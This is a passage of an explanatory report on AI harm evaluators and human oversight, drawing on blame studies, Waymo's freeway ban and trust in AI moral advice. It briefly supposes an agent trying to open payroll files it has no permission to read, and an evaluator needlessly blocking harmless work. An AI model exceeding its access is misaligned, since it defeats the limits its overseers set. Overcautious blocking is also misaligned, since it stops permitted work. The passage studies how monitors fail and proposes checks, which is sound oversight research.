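Many decisions don't require combining all three reports. Whether to block B's migration depends on the change in the chance of loss. Whether to retrain A depends mainly on the broken rule, and A would need retraining even if the company had been lucky and lost nothing. The prediction of people's verdict helps whoever has to explain the incident to customers. Sometimes a broken rule is also enough reason to stop a harmless act, as when an agent tries to open payroll files it has no permission to read. The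 evaluator can then block the act for lack of permission and still report that the risk of harm is low.

### Should people's considered judgments decide?

When an evaluator does assign responsibility, its developers could use reflective agreement to decide which human patterns to keep, retaining only those that people stand by after comparing the relevant cases. Under this standard, relevant rules would still affect causal judgments, but silly ones would not. The standard is appealing because people correct their own judgments, so developers don't have to impose a theory of causation on them.

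However, comparison doesn't always improve people's judgments. In Ryazanov and colleagues' study, it strengthened a preference for plans expected to kill more people. People can also still agree on a judgment after reflection and be wrong, as Güver and Kneer suggest when they compare the effect of relevant rules with framing effects.

Developers would also have to decide how much agreement is enough, since about a quarter of participants still gave the man with the wrong-coloured bags a different rating. Güver and Kneer's participants were all in the United States and read only three stories between them. People elsewhere might reach different conclusions after the same comparison.

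What people agree on after reflection also depends on the question. Suppose they compare the database story with a version in which the backup was optional. They could reasonably say that A was more of a cause when the backup was required. But their estimates of the chance of losing the data should be the same in both versions, unless they take the rule as a sign that migrations there are especially risky. Developers can check an evaluator's forecasts against how often companies actually lose data, which is a better standard for that question than agreement.

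## What happens to trust and oversight when people and AI evaluators disagree?

An evaluator that corrects people's judgments will sometimes disagree with the people who oversee it. Few researchers have studied what happens then. The closest evidence comes from experiments on accidents with automated cars and on moral advice from chatbots, and applying it to evaluators takes some guesswork.

### When a person and a machine both make a mistake

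*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and Bonnefon, 2020) reports five experiments on cars with two drivers. The main driver steers, while a second driver watches and should step in if the main driver makes an error. Either driver can be a person or a machine. In some stories, the main driver is safely on course until the second driver swerves and kills a pedestrian. In others, the main driver is heading for the pedestrian and the second driver fails to swerve. These are both-needed cases, because the death requires both mistakes.

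In the first experiment, 786 Americans each read about one type of car and rated each driver from 0 to 100 on blame and on how much that driver caused the death. The researchers analysed the two ratings together. When only one driver made a mistake, that driver's ratings were about 64 points higher than the other's, and whether the driver was a person or a machine made little difference. So the norm effect seems to apply to machines too. But when both drivers made mistakes, people rated the human about 17 points higher than the machine.

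People also judged a machine less harshly when its partner was human. A machine that was the main driver received an average rating of 57.2 with a human backup and 68 with a machine backup, although it did the same thing in both cases. Supersession doesn't explain this, because the backup makes the same mistake in both stories. Awad and colleagues point to earlier findings that people prefer to explain outcomes by voluntary acts rather than physical events, and say it is an open question which of these a self-driving car resembles.

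The table shows how much higher people rated the human when both drivers made mistakes.

| Experiment | Participants | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| First | 786 | 16.9 |
| Second | 382 | 17.5 |
| Third (the drivers must hit either one pedestrian or five) | 389 | 3.6 |
| Fourth (written as a news article) | 375 | 10.7 |
| Fifth (news article, nationally representative sample) | 2,000 | 2.6 |

The gap was in the same direction every time, but it was smallest in the most representative sample. Awad and colleagues warn that juries might blame manufacturers too little, as the press arguably did after a fatal Uber crash in 2018, when coverage focused on the distracted backup driver. A gap of 2.6 points on a 100-point scale only weakly supports that warning.

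Participants read that the car could have swerved into the next lane and killed nobody, but the researchers did not ask what else they imagined. People may find it easier to picture an alert driver than a better program, or they may picture both and still hold the driver to a higher standard.

Other studies disagree about who gets more blame. Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* describes a study of partly automated cars in which people blamed the automation more. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants mostly blamed the driver, even though they recognised that automation had made it harder for the driver to take over. Judges in *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* rated identical injuries as more serious when a self-driving car had caused them. People evidently don't consistently favour either humans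 or machines. How capable they think the car is may matter, and *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* (Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2024) links this perception to both blame and trust.

### Fewer crashes, but banned from freeways

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% fewer, or about 841 crashes avoided. The estimate compares Waymo's record with a counterfactual in which average human drivers cover the same distance in the same places. Waymo's record includes every injury crash involving one of its cars, whoever was at fault.

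Independent researchers found something similar in a smaller dataset. Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers over about 50 million miles, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways. Three of them had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 on November 5, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another had tried to pass highway patrol cars blocking traffic. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that the DMV called Waymo's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering work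 zones, even after earlier restrictions and fixes. Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt and nothing had been hit.

Both sides can be right because Waymo compares its cars with human drivers, while the DMV compares them with the same cars staying out of the closure. Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, so the 82% figure is not direct evidence about freeway driving. A crash rate also doesn't count near misses. If a car drives through a work zone and happens to miss everyone, it adds miles without adding a crash, which slightly lowers the crash rate.

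The closure rule was also relevant, unlike the sailor's-knot rule in the trash-bag story, because it kept traffic away from workers. We may also learn more from a violation by an automated car than from one by a human driver, which is little evidence about how the next driver will behave. If three cars from one fleet drive into a closure after the company has tried to fix the problem, the rest of the fleet may well have the same fault.

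In July, Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety offices, argued in GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026) that people should judge these cars by data from millions of miles rather than "a single viral video". That is good advice for estimating how often the cars crash, but less useful for finding a particular fault that the average hides. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that a viral clip showed the attempt to pass the police.

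The two views do conflict over what to do until the fault is fixed. Suppose that Waymo's freeway service would cause two more injury crashes a month in work zones than human drivers would, but prevent ten elsewhere. If its passengers switched to human-driven cars on the same freeways, a ban would lead to eight more injury crashes a month. If they took a Waymo on city streets instead, the ban might add very few. These numbers are invented, and Waymo's published comparison doesn't provide real ones because it excludes freeways.

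An evaluator could make either side's mistake. One trained only on crash records might approve driving through a road closure. One trained only on complaints about alarming incidents might keep cars off city streets where they prevent injuries.

### Do people trust moral advice from AI?

Myers and Everett (2025) studied trust in human and AI advisers in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*. Utilitarian advice recommends whatever does the most good overall, even if it harms someone. People expected AI advisers to be more utilitarian than human ones, and they distrusted advisers who gave utilitarian advice. Medical Economics reports that participants trusted both kinds of adviser more when the advisers followed moral rules, especially in cases of direct harm.

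Participants who agreed with an AI adviser's decision still distrusted it and expected to disagree with it in future, according to Digital Journal. In the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, Everett says that trust requires both accuracy and people being "comfortable with the kind of moral reasoning the AI uses".

Yet people can rate an AI's moral advice very highly. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes an ethics column for *The New York Times*. In the study, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, and about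 equally nuanced.

Eyal Aharoni and colleagues found a similar result when they showed 286 people ten pairs of passages about whether certain acts were wrong. According to The Psychologist, people tended to rate the AI's passages as more virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the high ratings to writing style.

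These findings are compatible, because someone can admire advice without wanting its author to make the decisions. Together they suggest that a reviewer overseeing an AI evaluator might accept a wrong verdict because the explanation is well written, or reject a correct one because it seems to excuse a broken rule.

Advice that goes against a common moral rule doesn't always count against the adviser, though. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes an experiment in which people facing severe dilemmas attributed more moral agency to a chatbot that sounded competent than to a warm one, particularly when it gave a utilitarian recommendation. In minor dilemmas, they tended to trust the warm chatbot more. An evaluator's tone could therefore affect how people react to its verdicts, but people who see a chatbot as a moral agent may still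 be unwilling to let it decide.

All these studies measured what people thought of advice about moral dilemmas, not whether a reviewer would override an evaluator's forecast of harm or would be right to. The dangers and checks below are therefore inferences from how people judge stories, and the numbers given with them are made up.

### The evaluator passes what people would condemn

Suppose a company uses collision records to train an evaluator for delivery robots. A robot asks to take a shortcut through a taped-off stretch of pavement. The evaluator estimates a one-in-a-thousand chance of a collision and approves the shortcut, but most people would say the robot shouldn't go there.

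A human reviewer might see nothing, because many systems would send her only the actions the evaluator blocked. If workers are often behind such tape and have to jump out of the way, the evaluator could approve the same dangerous shortcut for months, and the problem would not appear in the collision records until a robot hit someone.

Checking a random sample of approved actions can easily miss dangerous ones when they are rare. Suppose the evaluator approves 9,800 actions and 40 of them are dangerous. A reviewer who checks 100 at random has about a one in three chance of finding any of the 40. To have a 95% chance, she would need to check about 700.

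An appeals process could reveal the problem sooner, because a worker who had to jump aside already knows which robot to complain about. But the norm effect and hindsight bias also affect people who complain. They will probably report broken rules and bad outcomes more often than dangers that break no rule and haven't yet caused harm, so a complaint is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the evaluator was wrong.

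The company could then test the evaluator with paired cases that have the same tape and route and differ only in whether workers are present. If the forecast barely rises when they are there, the evaluator is missing the danger. If it rises as it should, and the pavement was empty that day, the complaint is about a broken rule rather than a bad forecast.

### The evaluator condemns what people would pass

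In the database example, an evaluator that forecasts harm should block agent B's migration once agent A has skipped the required backup.

The reviewer sees a warning about a routine request made by an agent that has followed every rule. If she sees A's skipped backup as the problem, she may override a correct warning. If the records happen to survive, nobody will notice the mistake, and she may conclude that the evaluator is too cautious. If the records are lost, people will probably blame A and may pay little attention to the decision to approve the migration.

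A stated counterfactual would help a human reviewer much more than a risk score. The evaluator could report: "If the migration runs now, the company will lose its records. If it runs after a backup, the records will survive." She can check whether a backup exists, and if the evaluator has overlooked a copy on another server, she can easily find the mistake. The reasons a model gives may not be the ones that produced its verdict, but that matters less here because she can check the claim herself.

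The prospect of blame may also influence her. In Awad and colleagues' first experiment, the regression estimates imply a rating of about 85 for a person who wrongly intervenes and about 76 for a human backup who wrongly fails to. If people judge reviewers the same way, she risks slightly more blame for wrongly overriding the evaluator than for wrongly deferring to it. The difference is modest, and nobody in the experiment was reviewing an evaluator's warnings. But a company that punishes only mistaken overrides would give its reviewers a strong reason to accept every block, including the wrong ones.

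Operators should also be able to appeal unnecessary blocks. B's operator, for example, should be able to show that a backup exists and have someone review the case. Without appeals, the company may never learn how much harmless work the evaluator is stopping, because a blocked action has no outcome to compare with the forecast.

### The evaluator agrees for different reasons

*Discerning What Matters* (2025) compares moral judgment with arithmetic. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to maths questions would repeat their mistakes, such as believing that division always makes a number smaller. Its perfect score would not show that it understood division.

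Suppose the evaluator and the reviewer both reject A's request to skip the backup. The reviewer rejects it because the company could lose its records, but the evaluator rejects it only because it has learned that breaking instructions is bad. She sees only that they agree, so she trusts the evaluator more. Its mistake will become visible only when a safe act breaks instructions or a dangerous act follows them.

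An ordinary accuracy test could easily miss the difference between an evaluator that considers only the rules and one that considers only the danger. Suppose that in 950 of 1,000 test cases, the act is either both forbidden and dangerous or neither. The two evaluators would agree on all 950, so their agreement rate would be at least 95%. If the other 50 cases include permitted acts that would cause serious losses, a reviewer who relies on the high agreement rate may miss them.

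Paired cases can reveal the difference, because they change the rule and the danger one at a time:

| Is the backup required? | Does another current copy exist? | Rise in the chance of loss if A skips it | Rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 90 points | Yes |
| No | No | 90 points | No |
| Yes | Yes | 0 points | Yes |
| No | Yes | 0 points | No |

An evaluator is treating the rule as the danger if its forecast of risk falls when the backup becomes optional, and it is ignoring what protects the records if its forecast doesn't fall when another copy is added. Cases that differ only in the rule must state the same facts about the risk, so that the rule itself isn't evidence of danger.

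The company should test its reviewers on the same cases, showing each person only one version. Their estimates might also fall when the backup becomes optional. If so, the evaluator and the reviewers agree because they share a mistake, and retraining the evaluator to match them more closely would preserve it.
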